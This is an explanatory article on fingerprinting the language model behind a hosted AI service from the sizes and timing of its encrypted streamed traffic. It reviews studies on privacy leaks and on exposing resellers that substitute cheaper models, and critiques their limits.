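# Identifying the model behind a hosted AI service from its network traffic

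## How a streamed reply leaves a traffic signature

A hosted AI service runs a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, on a company's computers and sends the model's answers to customers over the internet. Encryption stops outsiders from reading those answers, but they can still see when each piece of an answer crosses the network and how big it is. Since 2024, several research groups have measured how much an outsider can learn from timing and size alone, including the topic of a conversation and the model that wrote the reply. Security researchers call such a leak through a system's behavior a side channel. The pattern of sizes, directions and timing in a service's encrypted traffic is its traffic signature.

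The signature is a risk to users with something to keep private, but it might also be evidence for a customer who suspects that a service is delivering a cheaper model than it advertises. Both the risk and the evidence depend on the same few mechanical steps between the model and the network.

### From token to packet

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so the model must generate them one at a time, which makes writing slow. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, contrast this with checking existing text, which a model can do for many tokens at once.

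Most services hide the slowness by streaming the reply, sending it piece by piece while the model is still working so that the user can start reading early. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI traffic for network simulators, divides a simple exchange into four stages. The two computers set up a connection, the user's machine uploads the prompt, almost no traffic flows while the server processes it, and then the reply streams back. The researchers first identified these stages in unencrypted traffic from their own server, then saw the same structure in encrypted traffic from commercial services. If the customer turns streaming off, the reply arrives all at once, much like a file download, and an observer can still measure the wait but can no longer see the gaps between tokens.

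If a model writes 50 tokens a second, its inter-token time (the interval between one token and the next) is 20 milliseconds. Suppose it replies "The library opens at nine on Saturdays." and the reply splits into eight tokens, counting the full stop.

The server wraps each token in a small message with labels and bookkeeping data, which are usually much bigger than the token itself. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, reports 398 to 440 bytes per streamed token in the services that a mobile-standards group tested, while a short English word takes up only a few bytes. The server then encrypts the message and sends it over the network in one or more packets. The table follows the eight tokens through these steps, assuming that wrapping adds 400 bytes and encryption adds 20. The numbers are invented but realistic.

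| Token (with its leading space) | Leaves the server | Size before encryption | Size after encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 ms | 403 bytes | 423 bytes |
| library | 20 ms | 408 bytes | 428 bytes |
| opens | 40 ms | 406 bytes | 426 bytes |
| at | 60 ms | 403 bytes | 423 bytes |
| nine | 80 ms | 405 bytes | 425 bytes |
| on | 100 ms | 403 bytes | 423 bytes |
| Saturdays | 120 ms | 410 bytes | 430 bytes |
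| . | 140 ms | 401 bytes | 421 bytes |

Someone watching the connection can see the times and the last column, and that all eight messages travelled from server to user. They can't read the words, but the longest word still produces the largest message, and the 20-millisecond timing pattern is still visible.

### What encryption leaves in view

Nearly all such services use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Rescorla (2026) writes in the current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, that "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits." The specification lets either end pad its messages with meaningless bytes to disguise their length, but some AI providers began doing so only after researchers had shown what the lengths reveal.

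According to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), the size of the encrypted data equals the size of the original plus a constant, which is 20 in the table. The constant cancels out when an observer subtracts one message's size from another's. McDonald and Bar Or stress that nobody has broken the cipher. TLS is working as intended, and its designers never promised that it would conceal size or timing.

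Packets also carry the internet addresses of both ends, which often reveal the company the user is contacting. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a recent extension to the protocol from the IETF, which sets internet standards, aims to make connections to different servers in the same group look alike, but it doesn't hide the timing of the reply. Some researchers assume the observer has no addresses. For example, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, gave their classifier only the time, size and direction of each packet.

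### How the beat blurs

Real traffic is messier than the table, partly because services often put several tokens into one message. If the server in the example sends four at a time, the observer sees two messages, the second 80 milliseconds after the first. A slower model that writes one token every 80 milliseconds would leave the same gap. Message sizes help to distinguish the two cases, but not reliably, because the wrapping varies between services. Bouazizi reports an average of about 3.27 tokens per message in one set of tests, which at 50 tokens a second would stretch the gap to about 65 milliseconds. That count came from software at the receiving end, whereas an observer sees only encrypted packets, which do not directly show where one message ends and the next begins. Nguyen and colleagues point out that providers do not disclose how they group tokens.

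Messages can also collect in a buffer on the way and arrive together. In the measurements that Bouazizi analysed, half the gaps between successive messages were shorter than about 0.12 milliseconds. No large model generates tokens that fast, so many of those messages must have been held somewhere and released together.

Then there is network delay. A constant delay does no harm to the signature: if every packet takes 30 milliseconds, every packet arrives 30 milliseconds late and the gaps stay the same. What blurs the gaps is variation in the delay, which engineers call jitter. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, write a packet's arrival time as the time of generation plus a delay plus a jitter term. Subtract one arrival from the next and the fixed delay cancels, which leaves

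observed gap = true gap + (jitter of the later packet − jitter of the earlier one).

Bouazizi lists test settings with a nominal delay of 30 milliseconds and jitter of 10 milliseconds for good Wi-Fi, and 20 and 5 milliseconds for an urban 5G connection. If one packet on the Wi-Fi link arrives 10 milliseconds late and the next arrives 10 milliseconds early, a true gap of 20 milliseconds between them shrinks to zero, and if the order is reversed, it doubles to 40.

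Jitter has little effect on the average gap between packets in a long reply, because the average depends only on when the first and last packets arrive. A reply of 500 tokens at 20-millisecond intervals lasts about ten seconds, so an error of 10 milliseconds at each end changes the average by about 0.2%. An ordinary connection therefore preserves the overall pace fairly well, but it distorts the variation in timing from token to token much more. This makes identification harder, because many models run at similar speeds. Over a long route even the average can change, since equipment along the way regroups the data. Between Qatar and Sweden, Alhazbi and colleagues saw average gaps of 3 to 10 milliseconds at the source grow to between 57 and 176 milliseconds.

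The steady beat is a simplification. Nguyen and colleagues found a median of 10 milliseconds between clusters of packets in streamed text, with wide variation around it. They also tested an older simulation that sends one token every 100 milliseconds. Its gaps differed from the real ones by up to 491% of the mean, compared with less than 5% for a simulation fitted to recorded traffic. Some of the older simulation's error came from assuming the wrong speed. Pouryousef and colleagues measured typical gaps of about 19 to 52 milliseconds across ten models, so 20 milliseconds is a reasonable example but not a general rule.

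Because single gaps are noisy, researchers often look at bursts. Pouryousef and colleagues define a burst as an unbroken run of data-carrying packets travelling in the same direction. Its size and duration reflect both how fast the model generates text and how the server divides it up to send.

### Who can see what

An eavesdropper must be able to observe traffic somewhere between the user and the service. McDonald and Bar Or list internet providers, government agencies and anyone watching the Wi-Fi in a café. Carlini and Nasr add someone who has broken into a router, and *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) adds undersea cables that governments may monitor. All of these observers are passive, meaning they record traffic without decrypting or changing it. They can see its sizes, directions and times, and usually the addresses of both ends, but not the text.

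An employer watching the office network is in much the same position. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which looks at how companies find AI tools that staff use without permission, gives a lukewarm assessment of traffic analysis for this purpose. The method needs a recording point on the network path and a trained classifier for every provider, and it produces only a probability, without identifying the program or person behind the traffic. An employer that also manages the computers can instead check their logs, which record the program that opened each connection.

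Gateways are intermediaries that pass requests on to models run by other companies, and some unofficial ones substitute a different model without telling the customer. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider, so the gateway handles both the prompt and the reply as readable text. It can also regroup the tokens before sending them on, in which case the traffic that reaches the customer is shaped by both the provider's system and the gateway.

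The customer of a hosted AI service can read the decrypted reply, time its arrival and choose the questions. An eavesdropper has to guess from the encrypted traffic. Most of the traffic research works within the eavesdropper's limits, which makes sense for measuring a threat to privacy, but a customer checking a supplier has no reason to accept them. The customer still cannot see inside the provider's data centre or behind a gateway.

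### What "which model" can mean

The model behind a reply can be identified at several levels of detail, and traffic may reveal one without revealing the others. The broadest level is the developer, such as the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba publishes a family of models called Qwen in different versions and sizes, such as Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Other groups fine-tune a published version, which means training it further for a special purpose. MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, for example, is fine-tuned for scientific reasoning.

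Two copies of the same model version can differ in precision. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and money. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, reached one Qwen model through a commercial service and ran a lower-precision copy on their own small machine. Customers may care about the precision as much as about the model's name, and a provider can truthfully state the name without disclosing the precision.

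The last factor is the serving system, meaning the model together with the hardware, software and settings that run it for customers. One setting is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Carlini and Nasr say it can double a model's speed. It also changes the timing of the output, because easy passages come out in bursts. Hardware matters at least as much. The models that Alhazbi and colleagues tested ran roughly ten times slower on an ordinary processor than on a graphics chip.

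The traffic signature reflects the whole serving system, not the model alone. Pouryousef and colleagues concluded this after their classifier separated MegaScience from the plain Qwen3 model it is built on, but confused other models that had little design in common. Load also affects the signature. In the tests that Bouazizi analysed, one provider's chat service took 19.5 seconds on average over an unimpaired connection and 9.8 seconds over a simulated 5G link that should have been slower. The testers ran the two conditions one after the other, so a change in how busy the provider was may well explain the difference. If a signature changes overnight, the cause could be the model, the machines or the number of other people using them.

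### How researchers test a guess

The approach comes from website fingerprinting, in which an observer tries to identify the site someone is visiting through an encrypted service such as Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The observer records visits to known sites, then looks for the closest match to the traffic in question. Such work dates back to at least 2002, and related studies have identified the language spoken in encrypted phone calls and the videos people streamed. Pouryousef and colleagues note that later studies in the field, using real traffic and changing networks, found that laboratory performance may not carry over, and there is no obvious reason AI traffic would be different.

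Identification is passive when the observer only records traffic that would occur anyway, and active when the tester sends questions chosen to expose the model. Alhazbi and colleagues describe an active tool, LLMmap, that distinguished 42 model versions by their replies with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight exchanges. The tool needs the text of the replies, which the eavesdropper cannot see, so its accuracy gives an idea of how much identifying information the eavesdropper lacks.

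In a closed-world test, the right answer is always one of the models the classifier was trained on. An open-world test also includes models absent from its training data, so the right answer can be "none of these". The difference matters in practice because a closed-world classifier will still label an unfamiliar model as one of those on its list, perhaps with high confidence.

Four scores recur in the studies. Suppose a test contains 120 replies from model A, and the classifier labels 100 replies "A", 90 of them correctly.

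- Precision is the share of the "A" labels that are right, here 90%.
- Recall is the share of A's replies that the classifier found, here 90 out of 120, or 75%.
- F1 combines the two in a kind of average that falls sharply if either is low, here about 82%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each model, so a common model cannot drown out a rare one.

Balanced accuracy prevents a program from scoring well just by always choosing the more common model. If 900 replies in a test come from model A and 100 from model B, a program that always outputs "A" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

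Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. A detector might catch 90% of model A's replies and raise a false alarm on 1% of replies from other models. With 100 replies from A and 100 from other models, about 99% of its alarms are correct. With 100 replies from A and 10,000 from other models, it raises 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are wrong.

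## A 2025 study of timing in 26 models

Alhazbi and colleagues tested whether the timing of a streamed reply can identify the model that wrote it. They ran 16 small open models on their own hardware and used ten commercial models through the companies' websites. Their classifier usually identified the commercial model correctly, even on another day, from another country or through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic over an extra encrypted link to a server elsewhere. Most of its mistakes were between models from the same company. The researchers also suggest that customers could use the method to expose a dishonest reseller, but they did not test this, and their results give several reasons to doubt that it would work.

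### Why models write at different speeds

The small models came from Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. They had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and each fit on one consumer graphics card. In one comparison, six models repeated the same text on the same card, so neither the words nor the hardware could account for a difference in timing. Some models were still slower on average, and some had a less regular pace or slowed down at different points.

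Size explains much of this. A model normally has to read all its parameters from memory for every token it writes, so a bigger model takes longer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough upper limit on the speed of a model that is serving one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read in a second. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, compared the speed limit set by bandwidth with measured speeds. One test model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, takes up about 15 gigabytes. NVIDIA's L4, a fairly slow data-centre card, reads 300 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 51 milliseconds for each token, and Chen measured 62. NVIDIA's much faster H100 could in theory write a token every 4.6 milliseconds but took about 17, partly because starting each step of the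 calculation takes time however fast the memory is.

The 16 small models broadly followed the same rule. On the researchers' graphics card, the average inter-token time ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, to 9.9 milliseconds for Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion. But a model's architecture, or internal design, also affected its speed. Google's first Gemma and Gemma 2 both come in a version labelled as having 2 billion parameters, but the first Gemma took 3.1 milliseconds per token and Gemma 2 took 4.8. An IBM model with 3 billion parameters took 7.2 milliseconds, about as long as a Gemma with 7 billion. This is surprising because the IBM model has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token and should save time.

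Hardware had a larger effect than either. On the same computer's CPU, the models took between 20 and 140 milliseconds per token. The larger models slowed down the most, and the intervals between tokens became less regular.

Software can matter nearly as much as the chip. Chen ran three quantized versions of the Qwen model on the L4 card, and each should have cut the data the card had to read to roughly a quarter. The original model took 62 milliseconds per token, and the quantized versions took 59, 45 and 17. The third was much faster because only it used software that suited the card. It ran at almost exactly the speed of the unquantized model on the H100. An average gap of 17 milliseconds between tokens could therefore come from a quantized model on a cheap card or an unquantized model on an expensive one.

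Speed changes with use even when the model, card and software stay the same. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a heavier server load raised the time per token from 27–30 milliseconds to 42–70. Long conversations are also slower because the model has more earlier text to process. On the L4, Chen's Qwen model took 62 milliseconds per token with about 2,000 tokens of earlier text and 88 with about 8,000.

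Alhazbi and colleagues avoided most of these complications in their first round of tests by running every model on one machine that they controlled. This makes the comparison between models fair, but customers of a commercial service don't control the machine that runs the model.

### What distance does to the rhythm

The researchers then measured the small models with the client, the computer that receives the reply, at three distances from the server. The two were on the same machine, then on a local network, and then connected over the internet, with the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden. The table shows five of the 16 models. Each entry is the average gap in milliseconds, with the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the gaps vary) in brackets. The first column of figures is for gaps between tokens, and the other two are for gaps between packets, which may hold several tokens.

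| Model | Same machine | Local network | Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57 (101) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 6.2 (0.6) | 6.4 (5.0) | 125 (187) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.0 (0.6) | 7.3 (6.0) | 124 (184) |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 8.6 (0.6) | 8.7 (5.4) | 115 (159) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176 (306) |

The local network barely changed the average gap but made the gaps far more variable. The internet route changed both the averages and the variability, and the standard deviations across all 16 models rose to between 100 and 306 milliseconds.

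Llama 2 and Llama 3 show how much harder this makes identification. A common rule of thumb is that two averages differ convincingly when the difference is at least twice its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. If an observer records the same number of gaps from each model, the number needed is about

4 × (first standard deviation² + second standard deviation²) ÷ (difference between the averages)²

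With the unrounded figures, this comes to about four gaps on a single machine, or a few hundredths of a second of text. On the local network it is about 260 gaps, or around two seconds. Between Qatar and Sweden it is about 160,000, or more than five hours of continuous streaming from each model. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that each gap is independent of the last, which isn't true of real traffic.

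Averages can still separate very different models. By the same formula, about 30 gaps measured over the internet are enough to tell the smallest Llama from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. But for models of similar size, the average is nearly useless and can even be misleading. Ministral was slower than both of the larger Llamas on a single machine but appeared faster than either when measured from Sweden.

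The averages probably rose because the tokens arrived in larger groups. A reply that streams at 7 milliseconds per token is unlikely to have taken 18 times as long just because the client was in Sweden. If the whole reply took about as long as before, each packet must have carried roughly 13 to 21 tokens, depending on the model. The traffic crossed eight stages of network equipment and Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, and any of these could have regrouped the tokens. Most hosted models generate tokens more slowly than these small ones, so regrouping may affect them less, but the study did not test that directly.

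### Finding a pattern that averages miss

Because simple statistics failed over the internet, Alhazbi and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled recordings. It reads a stretch of traffic as a sequence and learns which parts help tell the models apart. When they gave it raw packet sizes and times, it memorised the training examples and did badly on traffic held back from the same recordings. It did much better when they gave it summaries of how fast, regular and bursty the traffic was.

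They then tested the classifier on new recordings of the 16 small models over the long route. Precision, recall and F1 were above 85% for most of the models. Microsoft's Phi models were the main exception, at around 60% to 70%. The classifier tended to confuse Phi-3 with Phi-3.5, which has the same number of parameters and a similar design.

So the rhythm is still present in traffic sent from Qatar to Sweden, although a simple average doesn't reveal it. The test conditions still favoured the classifier, because all the models ran on one machine and the new recordings came over the same kind of connection as the old ones. The classifier wasn't tested on a model that had moved to a faster card or a busier server.

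The classifier in *LLMs Have Rhythm* also used packet sizes, and the study does not report how well it would do without them, so its success does not show that timing is enough. In the larger 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, timing alone identified ten open models 66.5% of the time, compared with about 96% with all the traffic information.

### Ten commercial models

The commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus and Haiku, and four from Mistral. Alhazbi and colleagues trained a new classifier on traffic from the companies' websites, then recorded fresh traffic under three conditions. They report the results as weighted F1, an average of the models' F1 scores weighted by each model's share of the test data. Random guessing among ten models would score about 10%.

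| Test | Weighted F1 | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another day | 85% | Most of the ten, several near 95% | Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Another network (Sweden instead of Qatar) | 74% | Mistral Nemo, Mistral Small, Claude Opus | GPT-4o mini |
| Through a VPN server in Germany | 71% | Mistral Small, Mistral Nemo | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

These scores are good for a method that doesn't read the reply's text. They apply to short stretches of traffic, not whole conversations. An observer who recorded a long conversation would have many stretches to classify, but more traffic won't necessarily help distinguish two models that the classifier systematically confuses.

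The first test shows that the signature lasts for more than a day, but not that it lasts for months, during which a provider may change its hardware or software. In the second test, a website may have sent users in Sweden and Qatar to different data centres, so some of the drop from 85% to 74% could come from different machines or a different load rather than the length of the route. The same applies to the VPN test, in which the traffic would have appeared to come from Germany.

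The 71% result is a concern for people who use a VPN for privacy, because a VPN hides the AI company's address from anyone watching the user's connection but leaves the pattern of the reply largely intact. In everyday use, the pattern would often be harder to pick out, because email, video and other traffic from the computer would share the same tunnel. The study does not report a test with such background traffic.

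When the classifier was wrong, it usually chose another model from the same company. It confused GPT-4o with GPT-4 on another day, and through the VPN it confused GPT-4o mini with GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 with Mistral Nemo. Anthropic's models were clearly distinct from those of the other two companies in the first test. The researchers suggest that similar designs and shared servers could explain the confusion between models from the same company.

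If shared servers are part of the explanation, the classifier may be recognising companies better than models, because each company's website and serving system affect the traffic. Researchers could test this by recording traffic from the same model served by two companies, or from two very different models on identical servers. The tests on small models came close to the second arrangement, since all 16 ran on one machine and the classifier still separated most of them. This suggests that the models themselves also affect the traffic, but it is unclear from the commercial results how much of the 85% depends on that effect.

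The classifier did about as well with ten commercial models on another day as it had with most of the 16 small models over the internet. The researchers had expected the large commercial models to be easier to identify, because they thought more complex models would have more distinctive rhythms. The comparison between the two groups is loose because the commercial services were also handling an unknown number of other customers.

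### No repetition on newer services

The commercial models in the study are now several generations old. As of December 2026, there is no known published repeat of the test on newer commercial services. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is much larger, but they downloaded their models and ran them on their own server. *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November 2026 survey of the field, cites that benchmark as its evidence that traffic can identify a model.

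In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues recorded traffic from ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 while building their network simulator, which is the nearest thing to an update of the 2025 study. They found that packet sizes and gaps were much alike across the three services when each answer was sent all at once, and varied slightly with streaming. Qwen took longer than ChatGPT to begin its reply, but then had a similar average gap with less variation. Nguyen and colleagues did not try to identify models, and a classifier might well find differences that these comparisons miss. Still, the similarity gives some reason to doubt that the 2025 scores would hold today.

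They also found that the traffic depends on how a customer connects. A program using ChatGPT through its application programming interface (API), which is meant for other companies' software, opened a single connection to the provider, while the website opened several at once and exchanged extra data for the same prompt. Alhazbi and colleagues tested the commercial models only through websites, so their figures may not apply to a business that buys access through an API.

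### Could timing expose a dishonest reseller?

Alhazbi and colleagues imagine a company that claims to have built its own cutting-edge model but actually forwards each prompt to an established provider, returns the answer and charges more than the provider does. The company also blocks questions about the model's identity. A customer records the traffic and gives it to the classifier, which identifies the real model.

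The researchers did not test traffic that passed through a reseller. Their closest test used a VPN, which carries the provider's encrypted messages without opening them. A reseller, like any gateway, repackages the reply before sending it on, so the packet sizes would depend on the reseller's software as well as the provider's. A classifier trained on traffic from the provider's own website might not recognise the repackaged traffic.

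They also assume that the reseller cannot disguise the timing, because uneven delays would make the service worse and arouse suspicion. This seems too optimistic. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the reseller passes them on in groups of four, the first token in each group waits 60 milliseconds, which few readers would notice. Ordinary web software might group tokens this way even if nobody meant to hide anything.

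The researchers acknowledge that new hardware alters a model's timing signature, but they argue that providers seldom change hardware and that users of the method can recalibrate when they do. Recalibrating requires fresh traffic from a known model running on the new hardware, and a reseller's customer can see that the timing has changed but can't tell why.

Many companies can host the same open model, so it may not be clear which service to calibrate against. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined records of such services from late 2025 and calculated that choosing among hosts of the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 would have raised its average speed by about 90% compared with the developer's own service. A customer who treated the developer's speed as the standard could easily accuse an honest host of selling a different model.

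An honest company that had built its own model could face the same accusation. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) places the study among methods that aim to identify "which model from a known set is being served." All the tests were closed-world, so they don't measure how often the classifier would wrongly match an honest company's model to a known one, which is the figure a customer would most need in this scenario.

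A service may also defraud customers by advertising an expensive model and delivering a cheaper one, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. A smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice because its answers are likely to have a similar style. The classifier is also most likely to miss this kind of substitute, as the confusion between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 suggests.

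Some substitutes, however, are not siblings. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared the output of many services and found that one company's flagship, sold under its own brand, was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. Another output-based test, *API-TAIL* (2026), covers substitutes from other families and older releases as well as smaller siblings. Traffic analysis should have a better chance of detecting a substitute from another company, unless the reseller's own software obscures the difference.

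The substitute may also be a quantized copy of the right model. Alhazbi and colleagues did not compare copies at different precisions, but Chen's measurements suggest that whether timing would reveal such a copy depends on the software. One quantized Qwen model ran only 5% faster than the original, a difference that would be easy to miss over the internet, while another ran more than three times as fast.

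A dishonest service could also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests, such as one in ten. A customer would struggle to tell these swaps from the classifier's mistakes, because it mislabelled about a quarter of the genuine traffic on another network.

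## A 2026 benchmark of 60,000 interactions

In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues published a much larger test, with 60,000 recorded exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model about 95% of the time, even from answers to questions that were not in its training data. It relied more on the sizes of the pieces than on their timing, and some of those sizes probably depend on the server's software as well as the model. The benchmark is good evidence that models have distinct signatures on one server, but much weaker evidence that those signatures would stay the same on another.

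### How the test worked

The researchers downloaded the models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and ran them on their own server with two NVIDIA H100 cards. They used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summarization, writing code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests, which are meant to make a model misbehave. The prompts include writing a binary search in Python and the old puzzle about how many socks you must pull from a drawer to get a matching pair. Each of the ten models answered every prompt in 100 separate sessions, for a total of 60,000 interactions.

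A model may give very similar answers when asked the same question 100 times, so a classifier could score well by recognising answers it had already seen. To prevent this, the researchers split the prompts into five groups of 12 and kept all repetitions of a prompt in the same group. They trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating the process until every group had served as the test.

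The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were 168 statistics about the packets in each interaction.

The benchmark has many recordings but only 60 different questions. The repetitions show how much a model's traffic varies when the question stays the same.

### Three figures for one result

Pouryousef and colleagues give three figures for how often the classifier picked the right model from ten candidates. They report 97.7% in the abstract and introduction, 95.67% in the detailed results, and 93.2% as the baseline for their robustness tests.

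The 95.67% figure comes from one repetition of each prompt per model, or 600 interactions, and corresponds to 574 right answers and 26 wrong ones. The 93.2% figure comes from a test with four groups of prompts instead of five, so the classifier had about 45 prompts to learn from instead of 48. That makes the task slightly harder, but perhaps not by enough to explain the whole difference.

No experiment in the detailed results produces 97.7%. The figure might come from a run with all 100 repetitions, which would give the classifier more examples to learn from. The choice of score can't explain the difference, because balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when every model has the same number of test interactions. The abstract also differs from the body in other figures. For identifying the category of a prompt, the abstract gives 76.7% and the detailed results give 67.4%. The abstract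 also gives 2,838 recordings of AI agents working in teams, while the methods section gives 3,970. Perhaps the researchers wrote the abstract for a different version of the experiments.

All three figures are far above the 10% expected from random guessing, so the main finding doesn't depend on which is right. The difference matters more to someone acting on a single result, since 97.7% means one mistake in about 43 interactions and 93.2% one in about 15. *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes only the 97.7%. The 95.67% is safer to cite, because the researchers describe the test that produced it.

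### Which signals carry the identity

To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers sorted the 168 statistics into six groups. They retrained the classifier on each group alone, and then on the other five groups together.

| Group of statistics | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.17% | 86.33% |
| Packet size | 87.83% | 95.83% |
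| Timing | 66.50% | 95.67% |
| Order of packets | 48.00% | 95.83% |
| Rate | 47.83% | 97.33% |
| Volume and direction | 30.17% | 96.33% |

The classifier did nearly as well as it did with every group when it used only the statistics on bursts, the unbroken runs of data travelling in one direction. Bursts were also the only group whose removal made it worse. It did just as well without packet sizes or without timing because a burst has both a size and a duration, so the burst statistics contain some of the same information. The comparison favours bursts a little, since that group has 75 statistics and volume has only 10.

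Total volume was a poor way to identify the model because reply length depends heavily on the question. One model may write two lines in answer to a question about socks and two pages in answer to a technical one, and another is likely to do much the same.

Timing alone reached 66.5% in conditions that should have favored it. The researchers recorded the traffic at the earliest point where an observer could see it, before a long route could distort the timing, as happened between Qatar and Sweden in the 2025 study.

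Packet sizes should be more reliable than timing when there is jitter, which changes when a packet arrives but not how big it is. Similarly, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, found that classifiers identifying websites visited over Tor were much more robust to changes in the network if they ignored timing. However, Tor sends data in fixed-size pieces, whereas equipment on an ordinary route may regroup the pieces of an AI reply, which would alter packet sizes as well as the gaps between packets.

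### Measuring the leak in bits

A low accuracy score can mean that the traffic contains little information or that the classifier is bad at using it. To separate the two, the researchers also estimated mutual information, which is the amount that one thing reveals about another:

information revealed = uncertainty before seeing the traffic − uncertainty left afterwards

Information is measured in bits. One bit halves a list of equally likely candidates, so identifying one model out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

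The method comes from Li, Guo and Hopper (2017), *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*. They argue that accuracy can be misleading because every wrong guess counts as a total failure, even when the traffic has ruled out most of the candidates. Three bits of information, for instance, cut a list of candidates to an eighth of its length. They calculated that among 100 websites, a classifier that is right only 5% of the time could reveal between 0.06 and 6.36 bits.

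In the benchmark, the sizes of the bursts in a reply revealed 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten models. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing between 1.2 equally likely models, so in most cases there is little doubt about which model replied. The gaps between packets revealed 1.68 bits, which would narrow ten models down to about three. These estimates treat the statistics as independent of one another for any given model, which is only roughly true.

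Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the leak is a property of the traffic and doesn't depend on a particular classifier. It could still depend on the server that produced the traffic.

### A signature of the server as well as the model

The researchers think the signature belongs to the whole serving system, partly because of their results for two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters, so they should generate text at about the same speed on the same card. The classifier still recognised all 60 test replies from the base model and 58 of 60 from MegaScience.

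This pair was fairly easy to separate. Qwen3-14B-Base has not been trained to follow instructions, while *MegaScience* (2025) describes training the other model on 1.25 million scientific examples. Their answers probably differ greatly in length and structure. A customer who suspects model substitution would usually face a harder comparison, such as between two versions that both follow instructions well.

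The classifier's most common mistake was to confuse a small Phi model with a fine-tuned Llama, although the two have different designs.

The most revealing feature was the size of the smallest burst the server sent in each interaction. It was nearly constant for each model, whatever the question, and took eight different values across the ten models. Text written by a model should vary more in size. The researchers suggest that the constant may come from records the server adds to the reply, for example to mark its end or describe its contents.

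A constant like this could account for much of the result. The ten models have eight values among them, so if each model's value never varied, an observer who knew only the smallest burst size could name the right model 80% of the time. That size would provide 2.85 to 2.92 bits of information about the model, depending on how the models share the eight values. This is almost as much as the 3.02 bits from all the burst sizes together.

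One possible source is the model's name. OpenAI's reference page *Streaming events* shows that every message in a streamed reply from its service includes this name. A longer name would make each message slightly longer, even after encryption. Pouryousef and colleagues do not describe the contents of their server's messages, but many other servers copy OpenAI's format.

The ten names, as printed in the paper, have eight different lengths. The two models the classifier confused most often, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, both have 20-character names. The names of the two Qwen3 models differ in length by seven characters. This may be a coincidence, especially because the server may have used longer versions of the names. Researchers could check by serving the same models again under names of equal length.

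Even if the names matter, they can't explain the full accuracy. Their eight lengths would identify the right model at most 80% of the time, well below the 95.67% achieved, and the gaps between packets carried information of their own.

### If the host changes its software

If the signature depends partly on the server, a company that hosts a model could change the signature without changing the model. A software update might add a field to every message or send tokens in larger groups. A classifier trained on the old traffic could then wrongly flag a host that is still running the model it claims to run. The benchmark didn't test this, because all ten models ran on the same system throughout.

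In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested how a change of serving software affects identification from a different signal. They identified the models behind AI agents, programs that browse the web for a user, from the agents' clicks, scrolls and pauses on a page. They ran three models with two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other had an F1 score of about 83% to 84%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Training on both raised the score to 94% to 97%.

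They also changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. In a test with six models, the classifier's score fell from around 80% to between 10% and 21%, which is about as good as guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74% and 81%, so the models' habits were still detectable, but only by a classifier trained on each harness.

Packets depend more directly on the serving software than clicks do, so a traffic signature may be more fragile than the vLLM and SGLang result suggests. Changes in the service are also common. Li and colleagues measured hosted open models in late 2025 and found that several responded faster at the end of the study than in the first week after a provider listed them. The researchers think providers were improving their systems after launch.

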